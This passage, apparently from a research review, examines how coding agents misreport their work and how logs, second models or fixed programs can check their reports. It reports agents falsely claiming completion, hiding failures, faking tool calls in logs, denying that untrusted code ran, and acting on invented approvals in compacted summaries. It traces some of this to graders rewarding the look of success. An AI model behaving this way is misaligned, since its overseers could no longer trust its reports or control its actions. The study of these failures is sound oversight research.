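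The agents' products had the same problem. Of the 33 delivered agents with added features, 13 reported at least one outcome that their own records contradicted.

Other researchers studied tasks that had failed or could not succeed. Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, broke tools, removed files or planted decoy sources, and found that agents concealed the obstacle and reported success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing statements with the final state of simulated environments on two existing benchmarks and found claims of success that the state contradicted. Advani also found that language models used as graders can mistake confident closing language for success, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* notes. OverclaimBench adds a measure of how often agents misreport work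 they could have finished, which neither study provides.

Developers have started to track the problem. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic in its card for GPT-5.6. Readers cannot use these results to compare the two companies, because Anthropic's come from its own audits and OpenAI's from real use.

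### A study with few false claims

Dhuri's *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found much lower rates. The study mainly tested whether a one-page file of rules changes how coding agents behave. Four agents worked on small web applications, each with a three-stage task, and Dhuri checked the results with tests the agents could not read. An over-claim was a report of completion when fewer than half of these tests passed. Over-claims occurred in 11 of 504 stages, or 2.2%.

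In many of the 504 stages, the agent never claimed completion. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, claimed completion in 74 of its 108 stages, and Claude Code did so in 18 of 180. All 11 over-claims came from Codex CLI, making up 15% of its completion claims.

The agents also had few failures to misreport, because they passed 98% of the hidden tests without the rules file and 91% with it. All the false claims of completion came from four applications in which Codex CLI, working under the rules file, failed most of the hidden tests. In those applications, the agent falsely claimed completion in 11 of 12 stages. The low overall rate of false claims mostly reflects easy tasks and is weak evidence of how agents report on failed work.

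These over-claims also differ in kind from a claim to have read unopened files. One rule required an identifier that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice, and gave payment calls as an example. Codex CLI applied the rule to other requests too, so the hidden tests, which did not send the identifier, failed. The agent correctly reported that its own tests passed, and Dhuri considers its reading of the rule defensible. Comparing the report with the log would reveal no error, because the agent misjudged what the user wanted. The day-first assumption in the date-bug run is the same kind of mistake.

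### Why the errors favor success

Two findings count against the simplest explanation for these false claims, that agents lose track of what they have done during a long run. If that were the cause, agents should make fewer false claims when they have barely started reading, but in OverclaimBench, agents that had seen under 10% of the material were roughly as likely to say they had reviewed everything as agents that had seen almost all of it. Confusion should also sometimes lead agents to understate their work, and AgentSWE has no example of an admission that the record contradicted.

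OverclaimBench offers two explanations, both about training. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the model's attempts and training reinforces whatever scores well. If the grader sees only the final message, or relies on it too much, a false claim of completion scores as well as real completion, and an honest admission that the work is incomplete scores lower. The model then learns to look successful, which is usually called specification gaming.

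The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI. Its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI was reporting on its own model, but it also had access to the training. Other evidence is indirect. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. In another project, a model that learned to simulate tool results began adding assurances of success to them, which raised its scores from a grader but not its accuracy. Graders are not always this easy to fool. In one set of tests against a GPT-4 model, persuasive answers that contained no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

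False claims should be easier to spot when the grader sees the whole log, but an agent can also tamper with the log. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation organization METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents had expected the scorer to inspect their logs.

The other explanation is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training tasks but differs from the intended one elsewhere. Suppose the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported. Training would then reward a model equally whether it had learned to do the work or to report it as done. The difference would appear only on a task that took a long time to do but was still easy to report as done.

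Several findings fit this account. METR found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks, the simpler versions of OverclaimBench did not reliably produce false claims, and Dhuri found few false claims on small applications. But specification gaming predicts the same pattern, because a model that benefits from false claims benefits most when the real work takes the most effort. Training records could distinguish the two explanations. If specification gaming is the cause, the model made false claims during training and was rewarded for them, whereas misgeneralization requires no false claims in training. Developers hold those records, and OpenAI's account of o3 supports specification gaming, but only for that model.

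OpenAI also tried to remedy this by training models on tasks that could not be done and rewarding them for saying so. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs and misled the reader in 93.6%. The corresponding figures for the three Claude models work out to 65% and 73%, so the GPT models made fewer explicit false claims but disclosed far fewer gaps.

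This does not prove that the training failed, because nobody has tested the same models without it. The tasks also differ, and an agent that has learned to admit that a file is missing may not have learned to admit that it stopped reading. Similarly, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that standard safety training removed the bad behavior they studied in chat-like tests but not in tests where the model acted as an agent.

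Changing the agent's options may work better than trying to train the habit away. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models repair tasks with obstacles that often only a person could remove, such as source files the agent had no permission to change. Many agents kept trying until they ran out of steps, which the researchers attribute to training for completion. When they added a tool for asking a person for help, which made it acceptable not to finish, the share of runs that ran out of steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. This drop shows when agents stop, not whether their reports are true. The agents' requests for help almost always named the obstacle, but 35.7% described only part of what the agent had done and verified.

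## Who should write the report: the agent, another model or a fixed program

Errors in an agent's report on its own run mostly make the run look more successful than it was, so a reviewer might prefer a report from another writer. A second language model can read the log and describe the run, or a fixed program can extract facts from the log and the files without using a language model. The date-bug run shows what information each would have.

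| Step | The agent | A second model reading the log | A fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31: skips the export test | Can give its reason | Sees the edit, but may have to guess the reason | Counts one newly skipped test |
| 38: assumes the day comes first | Can admit that it guessed | Has to notice that the code settles an open question | Lists a changed line in the parser |
| 44: deletes the cache folder | Can give its reason | Sees the command | Lists the deleted folder |
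| 52: runs 18 importer tests | Wrote that all tests pass | Can compare this with the full run at step 23 | Reports 18 passes and no later full run |

### What agents can answer and what they volunteer

The agent's main advantage is that it has its reasons and observations in its working memory. This advantage is small when the log is complete. Xu and colleagues asked a copy of the agent's session questions about each run, and it answered 93.6% correctly, about one percentage point more than a model reading the full record. But that record included the agent's reasoning, which most of the SWE-chat sessions lack. When the reasoning is missing, perhaps only the agent can explain why it skipped the export test.

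A reader with only the agent's reports scored little more than half that, so agents can provide far more information when asked than they include in their reports. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested an obvious remedy, a form with a section for unresolved matters, using GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 synthetic logs. In each log, a tool accepts a query but never returns the result, and the user then asks a question that only this result could answer. When asked directly whether any data was missing, the model said yes every time. When it had to answer the user and also fill in the form, it listed the missing result in 29 of the 100 logs and wrote that nothing was unresolved in the other 71.

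In a second round, Rocchia compared each record with the prose answer next to it. The record mentioned the gap in all 30 logs where the prose did and in none of the 70 where the prose left it out, so the form disclosed nothing new. Adding "Be honest in your response" to the request, without the form, had a larger effect on the prose, reducing the number of answers that ignored the gap from 73 to 9. Most of the others still answered with the old data and mentioned the gap only as a caveat. Another call had generated the logs, so the model was not describing its own work and the experiment only approximates a self-report.

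The direct question worked better than the open space on the form, so a harness could ask the agent specific questions at the end of every run, such as which tests it has not rerun since its last edit. This would also help with problems the reviewer has no reason to suspect.

Agents also judge their own work leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software bugs and rate whether the patches were correct. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a working patch is rated higher than a faulty one. The AUROC was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new conversation as text from the user, 0.92 when the model rated it in a follow-up turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in a single response. The models inflated their ratings mostly for faulty patches. In another test, models were five times as likely to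 approve code that followed malicious planted instructions when they rated it as their own earlier output.

Telling the model that it had written the patch usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The model was lenient because of where the patch appeared in the conversation. An agent writes its closing message in the same conversation as the work, so the same model might describe the run more critically if it read the log in a new conversation. This is an extrapolation, because Khullar and colleagues tested ratings of short pieces of work, not reports on long runs.

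### Reports written from a compressed context

The log of a long run can outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In a process called compaction, the harness has a model summarize the history, drops most of the original, and lets the agent continue from the summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now routine, and harnesses often trigger it well before the window is full. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) lists Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the agents that use it. Each later compaction starts from the previous summary, so it can only discard more. By the end of the run, the agent may be reporting on early steps that it knows only from these summaries.

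A summary with a fixed maximum length must eventually lose information. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose tool reports coin tosses, where such a summary can't hold every outcome. The model also has to choose what to keep before anyone has asked a question about it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a constraint mentioned only once, in a few words, is easy to drop. If the harness had compacted the date-bug run at step 45, the summary would have had to keep the skipped test and the guess about dates, each a line or two in a long history.

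Compaction prompts are designed to help the agent continue, not to inform a reviewer. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding agent that summarizes its own history. The agent's prompt requests a "concise continuation summary" with constraints, decisions, changed files, test results and unresolved issues. Another prompt, reproduced in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), has headings for decisions, open to-dos, constraints, pending requests and exact identifiers. An agent that deleted a cache folder would have no clear place to report it under these headings.

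Compaction can also introduce false information. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave two small open-weight models office and coding tasks with an official record of which actions needed approval. At least 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's contained a restriction that did not exist. False approvals were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. These are minimum rates, because only summaries flagged by a program were read. In one run, a colleague approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The agent's summary mentioned the approval and a condition, but not the withdrawal. The agent renamed the folder in two of four reruns from that summary.

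Across two sets of tests, agents continuing from summaries that contained a false approval acted without permission in 24 of 120 runs, but never did so when they had the full history. Such an agent could sincerely tell a reviewer that it had permission. Chu's models are far weaker than current commercial agents, and the harness withheld the original request after compaction, which probably made the agents rely on the summaries more than usual. But Chu also cites a related problem that OpenAI reported in its own training runs, where it flagged 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27% of another's for instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

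*Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that an agent cannot detect such errors from the compacted context alone. However, the harness can keep the full log outside the context window. The agent could then recover the lost steps by searching the log before writing its final message, or a second model could recover them by reading the log from the beginning.

### A second model as the writer

No published experiment appears to have given human reviewers both an agent's own report and an independently written report on the same run. The closest is Xu and colleagues' rewriting test, in which a model reader scored about eight points higher with rewrites generated from the full record than with the agents' own reports. The rewrites also followed different instructions, so the change of writer may not explain the gain.

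The instructions for writing a summary also matter. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues kept the agents' reports and added a summary. An ordinary summary raised the reader's score from 51.2% to 51.8%, and one with a fixed structure raised it to 59.7%. A summary that targeted the kinds of information that reports usually lack raised it to 68.6%, but it was more than three times as long as the ordinary one.

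*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and people. It found that agents described individual commits (single saved changes) better than people did, but were worse at summarizing a whole pull request. This evidence is indirect because the study measured similarity between texts, not accuracy, and the agents and people were describing different work. Still, it suggests that an agent's account of one edit may be more useful than its account of the whole run.

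A second model has to work out the agent's intentions from the log, and it can invent them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked a model's list of 171 planned actions against the agents' own words and found that the agents had not stated 33 of them. Some of these came from the agent's description of a fix, which the model had mistaken for a plan. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) guards against this by instructing a summarizing model to describe observable actions and edits and not to infer correctness or reasoning that the log does not show. A report for reviewers needs the same rule, and it should label any guesses about purpose as guesses.

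Models may also favor their own work or that of related models. Most research on this covers models that score answers, and the results vary. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for the quality of the answers and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own. Some weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated itself. The Claude and GPT judges also favored other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effect was small enough to matter mainly when two models are close in quality. In *UDA* (2025), judges differed much more, with ratings from 38% below to 90% above those of other judges on one dataset.

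The same tendency appears in models that judge text about images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), nine of twelve pairings among Qwen-based models showed a preference within the family, while GPT-4o had little bias toward itself. Choosing a summarizer from another company may not avoid this bias, because research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favor models that behave like them.

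Whether a model writes more favorable reports about agents from its own family is untested, though one result is suggestive. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge claims from sessions that came mostly from Claude Code. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims in their sample that a human coder found unsupported. The model may have favored its own family, or it may have been too easily convinced because it is small.

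Adding more copies of a model does not solve this. Chu had two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 independently read the same summaries, and they agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa between 0.82 and 1.00). When Chu read 60 of the items without AI help, agreement with the two copies was only 0.38. Chu found a problem in 12 items where the copies had not confirmed one, and rejected only one of the seven they had confirmed. A second human reader, who judged half of the items, agreed much more closely with Chu than with the copies.

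A second model also needs the complete record of the run, including the transcripts of any subagents. Without those transcripts, it can only repeat what the main agent was told about the subagents' work, as in the subagent runs in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*.

### A fixed program and independent records

A fixed program can write much of a report without a language model. It can compare the files before and after a run to list what was changed or deleted. It can also copy the number of passed, failed and skipped tests from the test output, and record each command's exit code, a number that shows whether the command succeeded or failed. Software operations teams already process logs automatically in similar ways.

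A program can also compare an agent's message with its actions. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes one that uses only counts and fixed lists of phrases. It flags runs in which the agent claims that tests pass without running any, runs a destructive command without mentioning it, or edits files and then writes almost nothing. In the date-bug run, the check on destructive commands should catch the deleted cache folder. The check on tests would not flag the run, because the agent ran some of the tests.

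Programs are much less reliable at interpreting prose. Chu first used fixed rules to find false statements about permission. On the tasks used to develop the rules, the two model readers confirmed that 64 of the 87 flagged restrictions they read were false. On new tasks, they confirmed 76 of 235. They confirmed only 39 of 289 flagged approvals across both sets of tasks. Most of the wrongly flagged statements were true, such as a statement that an action needed no approval. Rules that search for dangerous commands can instead miss real cases, such as a deletion inside a script with a harmless name.

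The most reliable facts come from records that the agent cannot change. For example, *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (October 2026) tested 15 models on routine data tasks in folders that contained an untrusted file. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file that was created, changed, renamed or deleted. Together with the command history, this record showed that the untrusted code had executed in 62 of 90 runs.

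Thirteen of the final reports on those runs mentioned the security problem, and three of the 13 denied that the code had run. The independent records showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those three runs. A reviewer would probably find such a report more reassuring than one that did not mention the problem, because the agent would seem to have noticed the danger and avoided it.

Inspecting the folder after a run would not always have shown whether the code had executed. The code left a marker file when it ran, but in 10 of the 62 runs the agent had deleted or overwritten this file by the end. In another run, the code never executed, but the agent saved its own report under the marker's name, so a simple check of the final files wrongly counted the run as affected. A program that reports side effects therefore needs the history of changes as well as the final state.

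The study used one simple harness with no network access and ran each model three times in each of two setups. Three false denials are too few to estimate how common such denials are, and the agents may have suspected a test. The researchers recommend checking final reports against independent records, but they did not test whether this makes agents safer.

### A combined report for the date-bug run

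A fixed program can list the changed files, commands, tests and deletions exactly, but it cannot explain them. It makes sense to have a language model write the purpose and the open questions, but because models make mistakes about events, the model should not be able to edit the program's entries. Each sentence in the report should give a step number so that the reviewer can look up the step, although the number does not show that the step supports the sentence.

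The model that writes the report should work in a new conversation with the complete log. A model from a different family seems preferable, but the evidence for this is weak. If the log does not explain a decision, the harness can ask the agent about it and label the answer as the agent's own account.

Here is the agent's self-report beside a combined report. The additional step numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.

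| | Agent's self-report | Combined report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (model) | I found the cause of the date bug and changed the parser. | The agent changed how the importer reads dates (steps 15–38). |
| Files changed (program) | I added two tests. | Date parser (15, 19, 26, 29, 38); export tests (31); importer tests, two added (46, 47, 49). |
| Commands and network (program) | | 15 commands, including two test runs (23, 52) and one deletion (44); two network calls (7, 12). |
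| Tests run (program) | All tests pass. | Full suite: 212 passed, 3 failed (23). Importer tests only: 18 passed (52). No full run after the last edit (49). |
| Tests skipped (program) | | One export test, newly marked as skipped (31). |
| Deleted (program) | | One cache folder, not under version control (44). |
| Open questions (model) | | Do the files put the day first? The code assumes so, and the log does not confirm it (38). Did the export test fail before the agent's first edit (15)? The first test run came later (23). Does anything still need the cache folder (44)? |

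The combined report is longer but can still be read in a minute. If each listed number counts as a reference, the report refers to 14 of the 60 steps, and the omission rate falls from 0.933 to 0.767. With the earlier weights, which count edits and deletions more heavily than reads, the rate falls from 0.888 to 0.430.

The program's entries correct the claim about the tests and show the skipped test and the deletion, whatever the model writes. They also show that the agent edited the parser twice before first running the tests. The reviewer can therefore run the export test on the original code to find out whether the agent broke it.

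The date assumption is different because only the model can catch it. The program treats step 38 as just another edit to the parser. The model can easily spot the assumption if the agent wrote during the run that it was assuming the day comes first. If the agent only changed the code, the model has to recognize that the date format was ambiguous, and it may make the same assumption as the agent. The report would then list step 38 among the parser edits without raising the date format as an open question.

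## How language models condense long records and what they drop

A language model has to condense the log to write the purpose and open questions in the combined report. The harness can feed it the log in several ways, and each loses different information. Most measurements of that loss come from medicine and science, where researchers can compare a summary with a document that experts understand.

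### Four ways to condense a record

The simplest method is to give the model the whole log and have it write the summary in a single pass. With the whole log as input, the model could connect the skipped export test at step 31 with the three failures at step 23. But models do not use all parts of a long input equally. *Found in the Middle* (2024) examined attention weights, which govern how much each part of the input contributes to the next word, and reported that they were higher near the beginning and end than in the middle, even after the documents were shuffled.

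Summaries have the same weakness. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that summaries were less faithful to the middle of long documents. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), models had to extract passages to support their summaries, and all the base models neglected the middle. The reference summaries drew evenly on the whole document in all but one dataset. Training on shuffled documents could reduce the bias, but the quality of the evidence dropped somewhat. The models in these studies are now old, and current ones may do better. In the date-bug run, steps 31, 38 and 44 all fall in the stretch that a model with this bias would neglect most.

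Split-and-merge can summarize a log that is too long for a model to read in one pass. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) made the method well known, using versions of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarized each chunk, usually making it five to ten times shorter. The program then joined the summaries and the model summarized the result, and they repeated this until one summary of the book remained. People who had read the books gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, but the average score was well below that of human-written summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, since errors carry over from each stage to the next.

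A model that summarizes a long text in chunks can lose information in two ways. It can misread a chunk for lack of context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. It can also miss a theme made up of small details, each too minor to appear in any chunk's summary. Wu and colleagues gave the model its summaries of earlier chunks as context, but this cannot help when a detail becomes important only because of a later chunk.

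Suppose a program splits the date-bug log every ten steps. The summary of steps 21 to 30 records three failing tests. The summary of steps 51 to 60 records that the agent ran the tests and they passed, which is reasonable because nothing in that chunk shows that a larger test suite exists. When the model merges the summaries, the result can easily repeat the agent's false assurance that it fixed the three failures and all tests now pass, even though neither chunk summary contains a clear error.

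With running updates, the model reads the log in order and rewrites a single summary after each new part, as in compaction. A detail that the model drops is lost unless the model goes back to the log. In the date-bug run, the model might leave the skipped test at step 31 out of its summary because the skip looked temporary, and by step 52 it would have no reason to check whether the agent had restored the test.

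In the last procedure, the model fills in a fixed list of fields from the record and then writes the summary from those fields. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* did this for patients with heart failure. It treated each item that matters in the disease as a question to answer from the record, and it linked key details to the source documents. In a pilot study, physicians who relied on these summaries often reviewed charts faster and were no less accurate. A field makes the model look for an item even if it appears only once, but the summary omits anything no field covers. In the date-bug run, a field for deleted files would catch the cache folder, but the date assumption would need its own field.

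### Unsupported and missing content

A summary can include claims that the record does not support, or it can leave out important information. Clinical papers call these errors hallucination and omission. A single wrong word can be a hallucination. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, for example, a summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate".

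Each error has its own measure:

Precision = supported claims in the summary / all claims in the summary

Recall = key facts that the summary conveys / all key facts in the record

Six key facts about the date-bug run are that the agent changed the parser, added two tests, assumed that the day comes first, skipped the export test, deleted the cache folder, and ran only the 18 importer tests at the end. The agent's report has four claims, and the log supports three of them.

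| Version of the agent's report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Without the claim that all tests pass | 3/3 = 1.00 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| With that claim corrected to "my last run covered only the 18 importer tests, and they pass" | 4/4 = 1.00 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

Deleting the false claim makes the report perfectly precise but gives the reviewer no new information. Leaving out routine file reads does not lower recall, but it does raise the omission rate of agents' self-reports, which counts every step.

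Precision is easier to measure than recall because the claims to check are already in the summary. To measure recall, someone first has to decide which facts are key, and these judgments vary a lot. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade the same medical details by importance, and the models agreed barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa 0.177). With a written rubric, another pair of models reached 0.662 on a larger set.

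A human-written summary is not a reliable list of key facts either. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy. The notes came from two collections, and in the larger one, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies.

### How much summaries leave out

Medicine has the best counts, because clinicians have reviewed model-written summaries for both errors separately.

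| Study | Material | Missing content | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency visits, GPT-3.5 | 50% of summaries | 64% of summaries |
| Williams and colleagues | The same visits, GPT-4 | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |
| *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* | 147 sets of feedback from 10 physicians on chart summaries | 46 reports | 5 reports |
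| Lin and colleagues | 25 hospital stays, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 confirmed per summary | Not counted |

Models leave out relevant findings even when the source is short enough to read in a few minutes. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarized emergency notes with a median length of about 800 words. The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 reduced hallucinations much more than omissions. The hallucination counts are somewhat inflated, since in 15 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations the model filled in words that the hospital had removed to protect privacy. Most errors of both kinds were harmless, but GPT-4 left out a stroke alert activation in one summary and an eye pressure measurement in another.

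The figure of 5.6 omissions and the chart-summary counts of 46 and 5 come from *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small model to predict which sentences of a hospital record a clinician would include in a summary. A language model then checked whether the generated summary covered the 100 highest-scoring sentences. Two clinicians reviewed the ten top-ranked uncovered sentences for each patient without knowing which method had chosen them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as real omissions. The average was 3.3 when a language model judged importance in place of the small model.

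Ten sentences per patient is a small part of a hospital record, so summaries may omit more than this. But the figure would be lower if both clinicians had to agree. The method also learns from what clinicians usually write, so it will tend to miss anything they usually leave out.

These rates are for model-written summaries and don't show that people do better. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the model's summary above a colleague's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it left out less.

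A summary can also mention a finding and drop the words that limit it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the quantity (as in "parental warmth is protective"), changed a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When simply asked to summarize the abstracts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet included a broad conclusion in 40 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65 and Llama 3.3 in 89.

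Asking for accuracy made most models do worse. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries that experts had written for a medical journal. The criterion is strict, because a change of tense often does no harm, but it fits the date-bug run well. Shortening "the 18 importer tests passed at step 52" to "all tests pass" drops the number of tests and the time.

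Newer models were mostly worse on this measure. Claude rose from 19 (Claude 2) to 40 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and Llama from 51 (version 2) to 89 (version 3.3), although ChatGPT-4.5, at 41, did better than ChatGPT-4o. The researchers ran the newest models in March 2025. The newest summarizer named in the clinical studies is Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025. Better models have probably reduced both errors since then. However, the one direct comparison on the same notes, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, suggests that omissions fall more slowly.

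### Whether models notice what is missing

A harness could ask a second model whether a summary leaves anything out. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in its simplest form. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes, gave models both versions, and asked which lines were missing. On the code changes, the best model reached an F1 score of only 40.0%. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they tried scored at least 86.2% on code.

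Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because the attention mechanism looks up content that is present, and a gap contains nothing to look up. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7% on average. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single omitted step would be especially hard to find. The models tested date from the first half of 2025. An ordinary program that compares two files finds all the missing lines, but it can't check a summary for omissions because the summary uses different words from the original.

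Fox and colleagues' benchmark pairs a correct medical note with a copy that has one error, either a removed fact or an added or altered one. A model reads the consultation transcript and scores each note. Across eight ways of asking, the model scored the copy with added or altered content below the correct note in 79% to 94% of pairs, with ties counted as half. For removed facts, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. When the model had only one note to judge, none of the eight ways could usefully separate notes with omissions from complete ones.

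Changing the task helped models detect omissions more than changing the wording did. When a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note, it flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt asking for the same procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. Both methods missed most omissions, and both failed when the removed fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

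The eight judges ran without extended reasoning to keep costs realistic. A model from another family, with reasoning that could not be turned off, caught about a fifth of omissions with few false alarms. Fox works at Composo, which runs this kind of judge in production, but the results reflect poorly on such judges.

A harness should therefore ask specific questions, such as whether the report mentions each skipped test, deletion and assumption in the log, rather than rely on "is anything missing?" The model in Rocchia's experiment likewise reported missing data reliably only when asked directly.

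### What carries over to agent logs

The clinical percentages do not apply to agent logs. Physicians write emergency notes for colleagues to read, while agent logs are mostly machine output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) estimates that the log of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. In the notes Fox and colleagues studied, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, which gives a summarizer extra chances to pick them up. In a log, the repeated material is often routine, such as the same file read three times, while something as important as the deletion of a folder may take up one line.

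Related information in a log is also spread over distant steps. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) gives the example of an agent asking again for information it already has, which a reader can detect only by comparing the request with earlier tool results. To judge the claim about tests in the date-bug run, a model has to combine the full run at step 23, the skipped test at step 31, the last edit at step 49 and the partial run at step 52. Split-and-merge would put these in four different chunks. Cutting logs between the agent's subtasks and keeping each subagent's steps with the step that started it both help, but no way of cutting will keep all related steps together.

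A fixed program can extract part of the list of key facts from an agent's logs, which is an advantage over medical records. The method in *OmitEHR* would be harder to apply to agent runs because it depends on decades of clinicians' summaries, and agent runs have no comparable archive.

Summaries with structured fields have had some testing on agent runs. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* used a model to condense thousands of coding runs into four fields: the task goal, the context explored, the edits executed and an overview of the path. The aim was to predict an agent's score on a whole benchmark from a small part of it. Across four benchmarks, leaving the summaries out of the model that chose the test tasks raised the average error from 0.041 to 0.054.

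The researchers then converted each field into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects, and measured how similar it was to the task description and to the agent's submitted code change.

| Field | Similarity to the task description | Similarity to the submitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Task goal | 0.776 | 0.532 |
| Context explored | 0.502 | 0.533 |
| Edits executed | 0.530 | 0.670 |
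| Path overview | 0.468 | 0.441 |

The first and third fields largely restate the request and the code, which a reviewer already has. A reviewer would gain most from the context and path fields, because they contain more information that is available only from the log.

The summaries hardly reflect whether a run succeeded. On the same task, summaries of a passing and a failing run were only 0.005 further apart in embedding distance than summaries of two runs with the same outcome. For the submitted code changes, the difference was 0.033. This is partly deliberate, because the model was told not to infer correctness. Embeddings are also imprecise, and might place "212 tests pass" very close to "212 tests pass and 3 fail". The study therefore shows which subjects each field covers, but not which facts the model dropped. To help it identify relevant files, the summarizing model also received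 the benchmark's correct solution, which no reviewer of real work could supply.

None of the four fields covers tests, deletions or assumptions. In the date-bug run, a model could fill in all of them accurately and leave out the deleted folder. *GenMem* (2026), which summarizes runs so that agents can learn from them, has fields closer to a reviewer's needs. Its prompt instructs the model to list the steps that most affected the final answer, the concrete evidence, and the likely point of failure, or realistic remaining risks if the run succeeded. The skipped test and the date assumption would both belong under remaining risks, if the model identified them as such.

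*Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) adds a safeguard against lost wording. Its prompt requires the model to give source identifiers for every fact in a summarized field and to flag cases where the evidence is insufficient or the reader needs the original text. If the model raised a flag in the date-bug run, the harness could copy the line "212 passed, 3 failed" from the log instead of letting the model paraphrase it.

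## How software operations teams summarize logs and incidents

Software operations teams keep websites, databases and other services running, and they had to condense long logs well before language models could help. They use fixed programs to shrink the logs, and they write an incident report after a failure. Language models now do part of both jobs.

### Templates and counts

Machine logs are repetitive because programs write the same few sentences with different values filled in. A log parser recovers those sentences. *KELP* (2026) defines a parser as a function that maps each line to a pair (*T*, *V*), where *T* is the template (the fixed words) and *V* is the list of values.

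Drain is a widely used parser. *Failure Identification from Unstable Log Data using Deep Learning* (2022) cites a comparison that placed it among the most efficient of 13. The importer from the date-bug example might write these three lines:

```
Imported row 118 dated 2026-04-03
Imported row 119 dated 2026-04-05
Skipped row 120 without date
```

Drain processes them as follows:

1. It sorts each line into a tree, first by the number of words and then by the opening word or words. All three lines have five words, but the third starts with "Skipped" and goes into its own branch.
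2. Within a branch, it compares a new line with the templates already there. The similarity is the number of positions where the words agree, divided by the number of words. The second line agrees with the first in three of five positions, which gives 0.6.
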